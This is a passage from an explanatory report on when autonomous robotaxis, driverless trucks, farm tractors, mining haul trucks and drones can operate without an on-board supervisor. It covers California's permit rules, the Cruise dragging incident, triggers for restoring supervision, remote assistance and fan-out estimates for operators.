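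### Nuro, Motional and Waymo

Nuro, which writes driving software, has moved in smaller steps with the carmaker Lucid and with Uber. Nuro began road tests with safety drivers in December 2025, and selected Uber employees started trying the service the following April, according to Future Transport-News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service* (2026). In November 2026 the partners began testing with no one in the driver's seat in four cities south of San Francisco. Employees will ride in the driverless cars next, and the public should follow in early 2027, according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (2026).

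Before the November step, Nuro combined road tests, large-scale simulation and trials on a closed course in Las Vegas. On the course, empty cars had to handle crossing pedestrians and drivers who ignored the right of way, according to Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026). These are sensible tests, and running the cars empty there answers the objection that a supervisor may have been doing part of the driving. But this account gives methods without results, and an outsider would want to know how often the cars failed. The public launch has also slipped from late 2026, which Nuro's operations chief attributed to refining the product and finishing the permits.

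Motional, part of the Hyundai group, took far longer. It and its predecessor had carried passengers in Las Vegas with an operator on board since 2018. In December 2022 it planned to offer driverless rides the following year, according to Reuters' *Uber, Motional launch robotaxi service in Las Vegas*. But it halted the service in May 2024, after more than 100,000 rides, and shelved the plan to remove the operator. It gave the cost of each ride as the reason, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Autonomous vehicle company halts Vegas operations, lays off 129*. Motional resumed supervised rides in March 2026 and removed the operators on 2 December, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*.

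Motional started with fewer than a dozen cars and kept them off motorways and away from the airport. Its published evidence is a total of more than 1 million autonomous miles in Las Vegas, some of them with safety operators. CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas* reports that the company declined to disclose how many of those miles were driverless. That share matters more than the total because supervised miles, like the tractor owners' clean season, are weak evidence of how the machine performs alone.

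Waymo had the longest period of supervised testing. In 2017 it began running cars on public roads in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat, initially with an employee in the back, and in October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the general public there. Later that month it published a safety record covering 6.1 million miles with safety drivers and 65,000 without, so the public could examine the evidence only after driverless rides had opened. In California, Waymo had logged more than 13 million test miles and obtained seven approvals between 2014 and 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. The last approval let it charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. A court later upheld that permit, as Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* explains.

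A company that starts later may not need ten years, since it can use better sensors and software and learn from Waymo's mistakes. But it needs another way to show that its car is equally ready to drive without an on-board supervisor, and so far these companies have mostly offered mileage as evidence.

### The observer in Aurora's trucks

Aurora, which makes driving software for trucks, launched driverless freight runs in Texas in May 2025 with an observer in the back of the cab. Within weeks PACCAR, which built the trucks, pushed for the observer to sit behind the wheel while the trucks contained prototype parts, according to ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix* (2026). Aurora then moved the observer to the driver's seat.

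Aurora maintained that there was no safety or technical problem. A spokesperson told Lockridge (2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*) that the observer only monitored the trip and helped after a breakdown, and could have sat anywhere.

The observer's job is awkward because a person in the driver's seat can reach the brake and would surely be tempted to use it in an emergency, but Aurora had not asked that person to watch the road. After a crash, many people would want to know why the observer hadn't braked. The arrangement also complicates the evidence, because the nearly 440,000 driverless miles that Aurora's trucks had covered by the end of June 2026 count as unsupervised only if no observer ever stepped in.

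In July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation of trucks, built by International, that run with no observer. A member of its roadside assistance team may sometimes ride in the rear seat, but not to drive or supervise. According to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*, PACCAR and Volvo had still not fully approved operation without an observer, though Morgan Stanley expected both to do so eventually. Aurora therefore removed the observer by using another manufacturer's truck, while PACCAR's objection still stood.

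Besides its mileage, Aurora had a safety case for the new truck, completed before the launch. A safety firm, Edge Case, had reviewed it and found it well structured. Investors cared more about whether the cab was empty. FreightWaves quotes a Morgan Stanley analyst who called an empty cab the last significant milestone on the way to commercialisation. When a company's share price depends on removing the on-board supervisor, someone outside the company should have a say in when that happens.

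### California's permits

California has the most detailed system of outside approval in the United States. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out three stages, which a company must take in order. For ordinary cars they work like this:

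| Permit | Who is in the driver's seat | What the company needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised testing | A trained test driver | Tests under controlled conditions, $5 million of cover for damages, a description of its safety case |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 supervised miles across the intended operating domain, a monitored data link, a plan for police and fire crews |
| Deployment | Nobody, for a Level 4 car | 50,000 more miles, now driverless, and a safety case for deployment |

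California requires heavy lorries to complete 500,000 miles at each testing stage. According to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026), Aurora and another developer, Kodiak, received the first permits to test them in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed. Aurora has already run lorries without drivers elsewhere, but it must begin in California with a driver on board. It may count up to 400,000 supervised miles from other states if it supplies the reports California requires, but it must drive at least 100,000 miles in California.

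To run a taxi service, a company needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) as well as a DMV permit. The CPUC first lets companies carry passengers free under a pilot permit and later lets them charge, according to its letter approving a Waymo application (CPUC, 2026). As of May, Nuro could carry passengers only with a safety driver and without payment, according to AutoConnectedCar (2026). It therefore still needed several approvals before its planned launch. The CPUC is also revising its rules and published a proposed decision in September 2026.

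The mileage requirements are low. A fleet of 100 cars can complete 50,000 miles in perhaps a week, with each car driving 500 miles. If the fleet injures nobody over that distance, the 3/n rule supports only the claim that its injury-crash rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. Waymo's 13 million test miles are 260 times the minimum. The requirement will stop a company that has barely driven on public roads, but the DMV has to judge safety mainly from the safety case, which it may ask outside experts to help review.

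Some less prominent rules are better. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to match a test driver's instruction and experience to the maturity of the software, much as Koopman and Osyk recommended for the valley of degraded supervision. Each permit also has its own limits. Nuro's permit covered two counties, speeds up to 45 mph, light rain, and light to moderate fog, according to InsideEVs. If a company wants its driverless test cars to enter a new area, use a new type of road or go more than 15 mph faster, it must first put a supervisor back on board and drive 25,000 miles across the enlarged domain.

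That list of changes doesn't include new software. A company must give the software version when it registers a test car, but an update doesn't by itself require more supervised miles. This is a large gap, because an update can make earlier evidence much less valuable. Still, requiring 25,000 miles after every minor fix would discourage companies from making them.

The same company can be at different stages in different states. When Nuro got its driverless permit, all of Tesla's paid rides in California still had monitors on board, InsideEVs reported, though some of its cars in Texas had none. On 23 October, Tesla had permission to test with a driver in California, according to a California DMV list (2026).

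### Putting the supervisor back

A company that removes its supervisors should decide beforehand what would make it put them back. Otherwise it will have to decide after a crash, under pressure from the press and its launch schedule.

Cruise, a General Motors company, shows what can go wrong. In 2022 it became the first company allowed to charge the public for driverless rides in California. According to TaxiPoint's *Fully Autonomous Fare Paying Taxis Arrive*, the permit covered 30 cars on certain San Francisco streets, at up to 30 mph, between 10pm and 6am, and not in heavy rain or fog. Cruise then expanded quickly to several hundred cars and began running by day as well. In August 2023, after one of them collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet.

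On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over, which was its safe fallback, and dragged her about six metres while she was trapped underneath. A person on board would very probably have known not to move the car.

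The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said the video it first saw ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise replied that it had played the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to show officials the full video, sometimes over a bad connection, without telling them that the car had dragged her. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, which left out the dragging.

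Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide within days of the suspension. In 2024 it restarted with people driving the cars by hand, then moved to self-driving with safety drivers supervising. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before Cruise had returned to driverless service. The crash alone might have led to a short suspension and a software fix. The concealment did more lasting damage, because a regulator can't rely on a safety case from a company whose account of a crash it can't trust.

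California's current rules give the DMV milder options than suspension. It can reduce a test fleet's size, area or hours, or require a test driver or support worker on board in certain conditions, until the company shows with data that it has dealt with the problem. It normally gives 15 days' notice of a suspension but must act at once against an imminent hazard. A company that ignores a request for information can also lose its permit. The rules require cars to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, but this doesn't cover the dragging in the Cruise case, which happened after the collision.

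The DMV can also revoke a permit if operation poses an "unreasonable risk", a term that the rules don't define, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out. A company therefore needs more precise triggers of its own, such as these:

| Trigger | First response | Before the supervisor leaves again |
|---|---|---|
| A serious injury, whoever seems to be at fault | Stop driverless operation | Outside reviewers see the complete recording and agree on the cause |
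| A failure that the safety case had ruled out | Drivers back wherever it could recur | The company corrects the argument as well as the software |
| The car misses its own limit, for example by driving on into thick fog | Keep the fleet out of such conditions | Staged tests show that it now stops |
| Near misses exceed a number fixed in advance | Drivers back in the affected area | The rate stays well below that number for a fixed distance |
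| New software, sensors, season or city | Drivers in the first cars to meet the change | Enough new miles to support the old claim |
| Staff cannot explain an event, or records are missing | Treat it as the worst plausible case | Somebody finds the explanation |

The company can use the near-miss rate predicted in the safety case to decide how many near misses should trigger a return to supervision. Suppose the predicted rate is two per 10,000 miles, and the company restores supervision after six in a block of that length. If the prediction is right, chance alone will set off the trigger in about one block in 60. If the true rate is three times as high, each block has about a 55% chance of setting it off, so the company would usually notice within 20,000 miles. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

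Narrowing the operating domain is sometimes a better response to a problem than putting drivers back. Waymo seems to have done this when it took its robotaxis off motorways after two incidents in California, which Lautier (2026) mentions in passing in *Uber, Lucid et Nuro vont retirer les opérateurs derrière leurs taxis autonomes*. If the fault appears only on motorways, this restriction protects people at least as well as a supervisor would, and it doesn't rely on anyone staying alert.

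An on-board supervisor is harder to bring back if the car has no steering wheel. If Tesla found a fault in its Model Y robotaxis, it could put people back behind the wheel the next day. In a Cybercab, it would have to attach temporary controls, use an observer with only a stop button, or take the car out of service. A company should have very good evidence before it removes the wheel, because it loses its easiest way to correct a mistake.

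### The rider without controls

When no supervisor is on board, a passenger may be unable to steer the car even with a steering wheel within reach. BGR reports that Tesla's Model Y robotaxis don't respond when a passenger pulls on the wheel. California defines a passenger as someone with no role in operating the vehicle, and requires driverless passenger cars to have a two-way link to the company's staff.

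Without a supervisor on board, riders mostly have to ask for help themselves. Motional's riders can reach a support worker through the Uber app or a screen in the car. *Uber Robotaxis Are Now Driving Without Humans* (Miles, 2026) reports that riders in the Nuro cars should be able to call support and ask the car to pull over.

There are good reasons not to let riders steer. They may be drunk, asleep or too young to drive, and even a sober adult looking up from a phone has not been following the road. The pedal pressed to the floor in Katy shows how much harm one mistaken input can do. A working steering wheel would also let a rider or an intruder take the car anywhere. And if riders could take over, the company might be tempted to blame them when they didn't.

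But riders sometimes have information that the car lacks. They can smell smoke, feel ill, or recognise someone they fear waiting at the kerb. They may also see a danger that the software has missed. Jalopnik mentions that Tesla's driver-supervised software had again failed to stop at an active railway crossing. In a driverless car at 30 mph, a request to pull over would be little help to a rider who saw the lights flashing, because the car could travel 100 metres while searching for a space. Hard braking would stop it in about 13 metres.

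A person's authority over a machine can exceed their responsibility for it, so a company can let riders stop the car without requiring them to watch the road. Riders know when they want to get out but usually can't judge a swerve. That supports giving them two controls, one for pulling over somewhere convenient and a guarded one for braking immediately.

The emergency control would occasionally do harm. A child might press it on a fast road with a lorry close behind. A rider might press it on railway tracks, where the car should roll clear before it stops. If strangers surround the car, the rider will not want it to stop, and only someone on the support call can help. The call needs a network connection, but the brake control and the door handles should work without one.

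## Supervising several machines from a distance

When a machine no longer has a human on board, part of the supervision often moves to a remote office, where one person may deal with many machines. In a driverless taxi service, for example, office staff answer passengers' requests for help and may also answer queries from the car. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, even claims that all robotaxis have remote drivers. Companies object to the word "drivers", with some reason, but his main argument, that the car and its remote helper have to be acceptably safe together, doesn't depend on it.

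### Driving, advising and stopping

A remote operator may drive the machine, advise it or only be able to stop it. A poor connection affects each job differently:

| Job | What the human does | Effect of a delay | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Steers and brakes by video | The picture is old, and the command arrives later still | Nobody is driving, so the machine must stop by itself |
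| Remote advice | Answers questions or suggests a path while the machine keeps control | The answer may no longer fit the scene | The machine carries on without an answer, or finds somewhere to stop |
| Monitoring with a stop command | Watches, and can order a stop | The machine travels further before stopping | The order can't arrive, so the machine must stop when it loses the signal |

Remote staff mostly give advice to driverless vehicles on American roads. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied that Aurora's staff can only give a truck information, for example about an unusual road closure. The truck's software acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck should take a safe action by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

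Tesla also allows remote driving, as a last resort. According to Tesla's reply to Senator Edward J. Markey, a remote operator can take direct control only when the car is at or below 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The low limit makes sense because a car covers only 1.3 metres in that time at 10 mph, compared with about 9 metres at 65 mph.

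The companies that disclosed their average one-way delays reported about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. The senator's staff consider this range a serious risk, though they acknowledge that no research or federal standard establishes what delay makes remote *advice* dangerous. Their concern seems overstated for advice, because the car does its own emergency braking and a person needs seconds to understand the scene anyway.

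Wrong advice is a bigger problem. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker, according to an NTSB investigation that the senator's office cites. Every company assured the senator that its software would ignore dangerous suggestions. Software can check a suggested path for obstacles, but it is less able to check a worker's answer when it requested help because its own sensors and rules hadn't settled the question.

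A stop command is the simplest of the three to build, but it works only if somebody is watching when the machine needs to stop. It also needs a regular signal to confirm that the connection still works. If the farmer's tractor stops after two seconds without that signal, it travels 5.6 metres at 10 km/h before it begins to brake. A shorter wait would protect people better but cause more needless stops.

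The three jobs also differ in how many machines one person can handle. Someone who starts driving one machine remotely has, in practice, stopped supervising the others. California's vehicle rules of April 2026 set separate standards for remote drivers and remote assistants, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* The rules also require a two-way link with a 30-second response time for police and fire crews, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*.

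### The fan-out estimate

The number of machines that one person can operate effectively is called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a machine can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is roughly how long it takes to help it:

machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

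If a contractor's tractors each work alone for 20 minutes and then need 2 minutes of help, one person can run 20/2 + 1 = 11 of them. After helping one tractor, the operator has 20 minutes to help the other ten before the first needs help again.

This works only if the tractors take turns perfectly. If their calls are independent and somebody answers each one at once, every tractor needs help for 2 minutes in 22, or one-eleventh of the time. The probability that two or more need help at the same moment is

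1 − (10/11)¹¹ − (10/11)¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

So about 26% of the time, a lone operator would already have more calls than one person can handle. In practice it's worse, because calls that wait pile up. The figures below assume that both the time between calls and the length of each call vary randomly around the same averages (with exponential distributions):

| Tractors per operator | Operator busy | At least one tractor waiting | Average wait before help |
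|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% of the time | 15% of the time | 0.9 minutes |
| 8 | 66% | 39% | 2.2 minutes |
| 11 | 84% | 66% | 4.3 minutes |

A tractor that can stop safely in its field can wait four minutes and lose only a little work, but a car that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance, as one did in Austin. The acceptable number of machines therefore depends on how long each one can safely wait, a factor the fan-out formula leaves out. A machine that has no safe way to wait needs its own operator.

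If two operators share 22 tractors, so that whoever is free takes the next call, the average wait falls from 4.3 minutes to about 3. But sharing doesn't help much when the calls have a common cause. If all 22 tractors lose their satellite signal together, the last one will wait about 20 minutes. A manager has to plan for simultaneous failures as well as ordinary conditions, by keeping extra staff on call or by making sure that every tractor can stop and stay stopped.

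Slowing the machines down raises the estimate but may not get more work done. At half speed, a tractor that needs help once per field might run alone for 40 minutes, and the formula would then give 21 tractors. On average 20 of them would be working, and they would do as much work as ten at full speed. Slower tractors can still be worth having because they are easier to stop.

Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Goodrich found that people often step in before a robot detects a problem, for example when it wanders into a dead end, and that people who distrust a robot step in sooner. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead base their estimate on how long a robot stays active, but an active robot can still be unsafe to ignore. The farmer's original tractor could steer itself for an hour, but it had no obstacle detection, so its safe neglect time was only a few seconds.

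### What happens with real operators

Experiments suggest that the simple formula is much too generous. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to it:

machines per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the contractor's tractors wait an average of three minutes for help, the estimate falls from 11 to 20/5 + 1 = 5.

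A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. To study these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had people supervise four simulated military drones. The drones flew planned routes to their targets, while the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, in some versions, armed and fired the weapons. Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. For the contractor, a 67% cut would reduce the 11 tractors to about four, and a 36% cut would reduce them to about seven.

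Every operator in that experiment had four drones, so the results show how badly the formula can overestimate capacity, but not how awareness declines as a fleet grows. Other simulations that Cummings and Mitchell review found that one person could control from one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on how much the vehicles did alone. They also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the contractor's limit is about eight tractors, even if the operator notices every call immediately.

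Adding more machines eventually stops helping. Olsen and Goodrich describe a plateau where the operator is overloaded or the robots get in each other's way. Each extra robot also makes the others harder to help, because the operator has more to remember about what each one was doing. They suggest finding the plateau by repeating a task with increasing numbers of robots. A quicker method is to give someone more robots than they can use and count how many are working effectively at any moment.

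*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer model that is more accurate than the commonly used ones based on neglect time. Goodrich, a founder of the neglect-time approach, co-wrote the paper. A contractor with real tractors would still learn more from a trial than from any of these formulas. She could start with two tractors, add one at a time, and record how long each one waits and how many problems the operator finds late.

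An overloaded operator will also be tempted to let the machines do more without approval. The naval design by van Tuijn and colleagues allows planners to lock critical actions before a mission so that nobody can switch them to automatic during it. This is a sensible precaution because an overloaded operator is poorly placed to decide which actions need human approval.

### Waymo's remote staff

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent, far more than one person could watch.

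Waymo's remote agents respond to requests from its cars and don't try to watch them. According to the company's letter to a senator, a car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and an available agent with the right training answers. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the car is empty or clean. For others, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle, and the car's software can reject the suggestion. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to a shared pool. A more experienced team in the United States handles collisions, talks to police and riders, and arranges towing.

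About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The typical one-way delay was 250 milliseconds from the Philippines and 150 milliseconds from the American centres. Waymo doesn't use remote driving, but its American specialists have a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February, nobody had used it outside training.

The senator's staff object that the agents in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences, not American ones. Waymo trains them on local road rules and retests every agent twice a year. Knowing the rules matters, as the school bus shows, but a licence is only an indirect check of that knowledge. The share of questions that agents answer wrongly would be better evidence, but Waymo hasn't published it.

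None of the seven companies disclosed how often remote staff help their vehicles. Waymo said only that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. It is also hard to infer the rate from Waymo's figure of 70 agents. Its cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents were busy 70% of the time, they could give about 5,900 answers an hour, or one every four miles. But 70 agents would also be a reasonable number if cars needed help a hundred times less often and Waymo wanted short waits at busy times.

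The number of agents on duty matters most when many cars call at once. Suppose a power cut darkens the traffic lights across a city and 300 cars ask for help at the same time. If every agent were free and each answer took 30 seconds, the last cars would wait about two minutes, possibly in the middle of junctions. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, in response, adds staff, moves calls to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis is important because a company can take cars off the road faster than it can train people.

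Nobody corrects a mistake that the car's software hasn't detected, as with any machine that controls when it requests help. Remote advice mostly keeps the cars moving, and the cars have to avoid collisions themselves.

### Tractors and haul trucks on closed sites

A slow machine on a closed site can do without constant supervision sooner than a car can, because it can usually stop where it is and the owner can control who gets near it. The tractor in the farmer's delegation table headed for an obstacle about once every 200 hours. If a fence and a morning check reduced that to once every 10,000 hours, they would prevent as many collisions as a supervisor who catches 49 obstacles out of 50, and the tractor would meet her target with nobody watching, even though it can't detect anything.

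Low speed helps too. A tractor that brakes at 3 metres per second squared on firm soil stops from 10 km/h in about 1.3 metres, compared with 67 metres for the car at 110 km/h. Its obstacle sensor therefore needs to work only at short range, and the software can stop the tractor for anything doubtful with little risk of a collision from behind.

Mines take access control furthest. A mine with driverless haul trucks normally sets aside a zone for them, with gates or barriers and a record of who is inside. People who drive into the zone need training, and their vehicles carry equipment that reports their position to the trucks. The trucks also have obstacle sensors. Control room staff assign routes and deal with stopped trucks. People in the zone can use a radio device to stop the trucks around them, so a surveyor who sees a truck approaching can stop it without having to explain the problem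 to anyone first.

These layers protect people only if they fail independently. If the position reports and the stop command use the same radio network, one fault could disable both, so the trucks must stop when they lose the connection. Somebody also has to make sure the zone is clear before restarting them.

The international standard ISO 17757 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in earth-moving and mining, and ISO 18497 covers partly automated and autonomous farm machinery. The 2024 edition of ISO 18497 has separate parts on obstacle protection, operating zones and testing. Treating obstacle protection and operating zones separately is useful because a tractor with a good obstacle sensor may still be unsafe in a field that anyone can enter, and fencing the field doesn't stop the tractor from driving into a ditch.

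The argument for leaving these machines alone has several weak points. Most mines can keep strangers out, but a farm may have walkers on a public footpath, a neighbour looking for a dog or a delivery driver who takes the wrong gate. None of these people has been trained, and a morning check can't rule out someone arriving later in the day.

Children are a harder case because many live on farms. A child may climb through a fence that stops cattle, hide in tall wheat or run towards a familiar tractor. Low speed gives limited protection, since a machine weighing several tonnes can kill someone even at walking pace. Before leaving a tractor alone, a farmer with young children needs either to have a sensor that reliably detects a small person in that crop or to know for certain where the children are.

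Slopes make machines harder to stop safely. Suppose a loaded haul truck travelling at 40 km/h can brake at 2 metres per second squared on level ground, where it stops in about 31 metres. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity cancels nearly half of that braking, so the truck needs about 60 metres, and more in mud. A tractor that stops on a steep bank may slide or tip over, so its owner should choose safe stopping places before sending it there.

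Tractors and haul trucks also raise dust, which can block the sensors meant to replace the supervisor. The machine keeps stopping if its software treats dust as an obstacle, but filtering out the dust may also filter out a person. Because dry ground affects the whole fleet, several machines may need help at the same time, when the operator's video is hardest to read.

### California's rule on tractors

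California mostly requires someone to be aboard. Under its workplace safety code, self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power must "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). An operator may control the machine from somewhere other than the normal driving position, but must stay within 10 feet of the controls, see the path ahead and keep the speed to 2 mph or less. The rule dates from the 1970s and was a response to rollovers and workers jumping off moving machines, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*. Cal/OSHA, the state's safety agency, noted that federal workplace rules have no equivalent.

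California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board has twice refused to change the rule. It denied a 2019 petition after Cal/OSHA found too little research on the safety of autonomous equipment. According to the board, Monarch Tractor asked in December 2021 for an exception based on the conditions of a temporary trial that Cal/OSHA had allowed. The board refused again and told its staff to monitor the trial.

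An advisory committee on the subject last met in August 2025. The Mendocino Voice found that staff had drafted options but not published them, and that the board had given no formal notice of a new rule by 31 August 2026. The old requirement therefore still applied.

Michael Miiller, who represented wine-grape growers on the committee, says the process is stuck because unions want data from California farms and the law prevents anyone from collecting it. He is partly right, because only work near people can show how workers behave around a driverless tractor. But growers could still use dummies in empty fields to test whether a tractor stops for something shaped like a person. Trials like Monarch's could then add workers gradually, with someone ready to stop the machine.

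Agri-Pulse reports that a Cal/OSHA memo allows driverless machines where no workers are in the danger zone. Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner thinks that a field with no employees isn't a workplace under Cal/OSHA's authority, but the agency hasn't confirmed this. Near Hopland, six robots weighing about 900 pounds each treat 200 acres of vines with ultraviolet light at night. Nobody rides them, but a person in the field controls them.

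A workplace rule of this kind protects employees, so a field that counts as empty under Cal/OSHA's rule may still contain the farmer's daughter or a walker. Complying with the rule therefore doesn't show that the field is safe to leave unsupervised.

The commissioner also argues that any new rule should distinguish light robots from full-size tractors. That seems right, provided the rule is based on what the machine does as well as its weight. A light robot with a spinning blade may be more dangerous to a child than a heavier one that carries lamps.

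### Drones beyond sight

A pilot who can see a drone can also see what it might hit. Once the drone is out of sight, the pilot depends on its sensors, a data link and information about other aircraft. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that under Part 107, the current US rules, most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond the sight of the pilot or an observer.

The Federal Aviation Administration has proposed a framework, Part 108, for routine flights of this kind. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the agency had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, which had been under government review since July. The waiver system was still in force on 3 December.

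A drone that loses its link may hover, return or land, depending on its design and surroundings, and any of these can be the wrong choice. Hovering uses up the battery, the route home may cross another aircraft's path, and the ground below may be a road. Waiting for a busy operator is also a bigger problem for a drone than for a tractor, because the average wait of 4.3 minutes with 11 machines would use about a sixth of a 25-minute battery.

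The most disputed part of the proposal is its rule on who gives way. A drone flying under Part 108 would generally have priority over a crewed aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position. Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, lists the other exceptions, which cover busy controlled airspace, aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, and the most densely populated areas. Many commenters thought different rules for different areas would confuse people.

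The proposal would give pilots a good reason to broadcast their position, which a drone can detect more easily than it can see a small plane. But pilots who don't broadcast would have to avoid drones they can hardly see. At 185 km/h, a pilot who spots a small drone 300 metres ahead has less than six seconds to recognise it and turn. Because a pilot who is required to yield may be unable to, a drone that flies out of its operator's sight should be able to detect and avoid aircraft that aren't broadcasting, whoever has the right of way.
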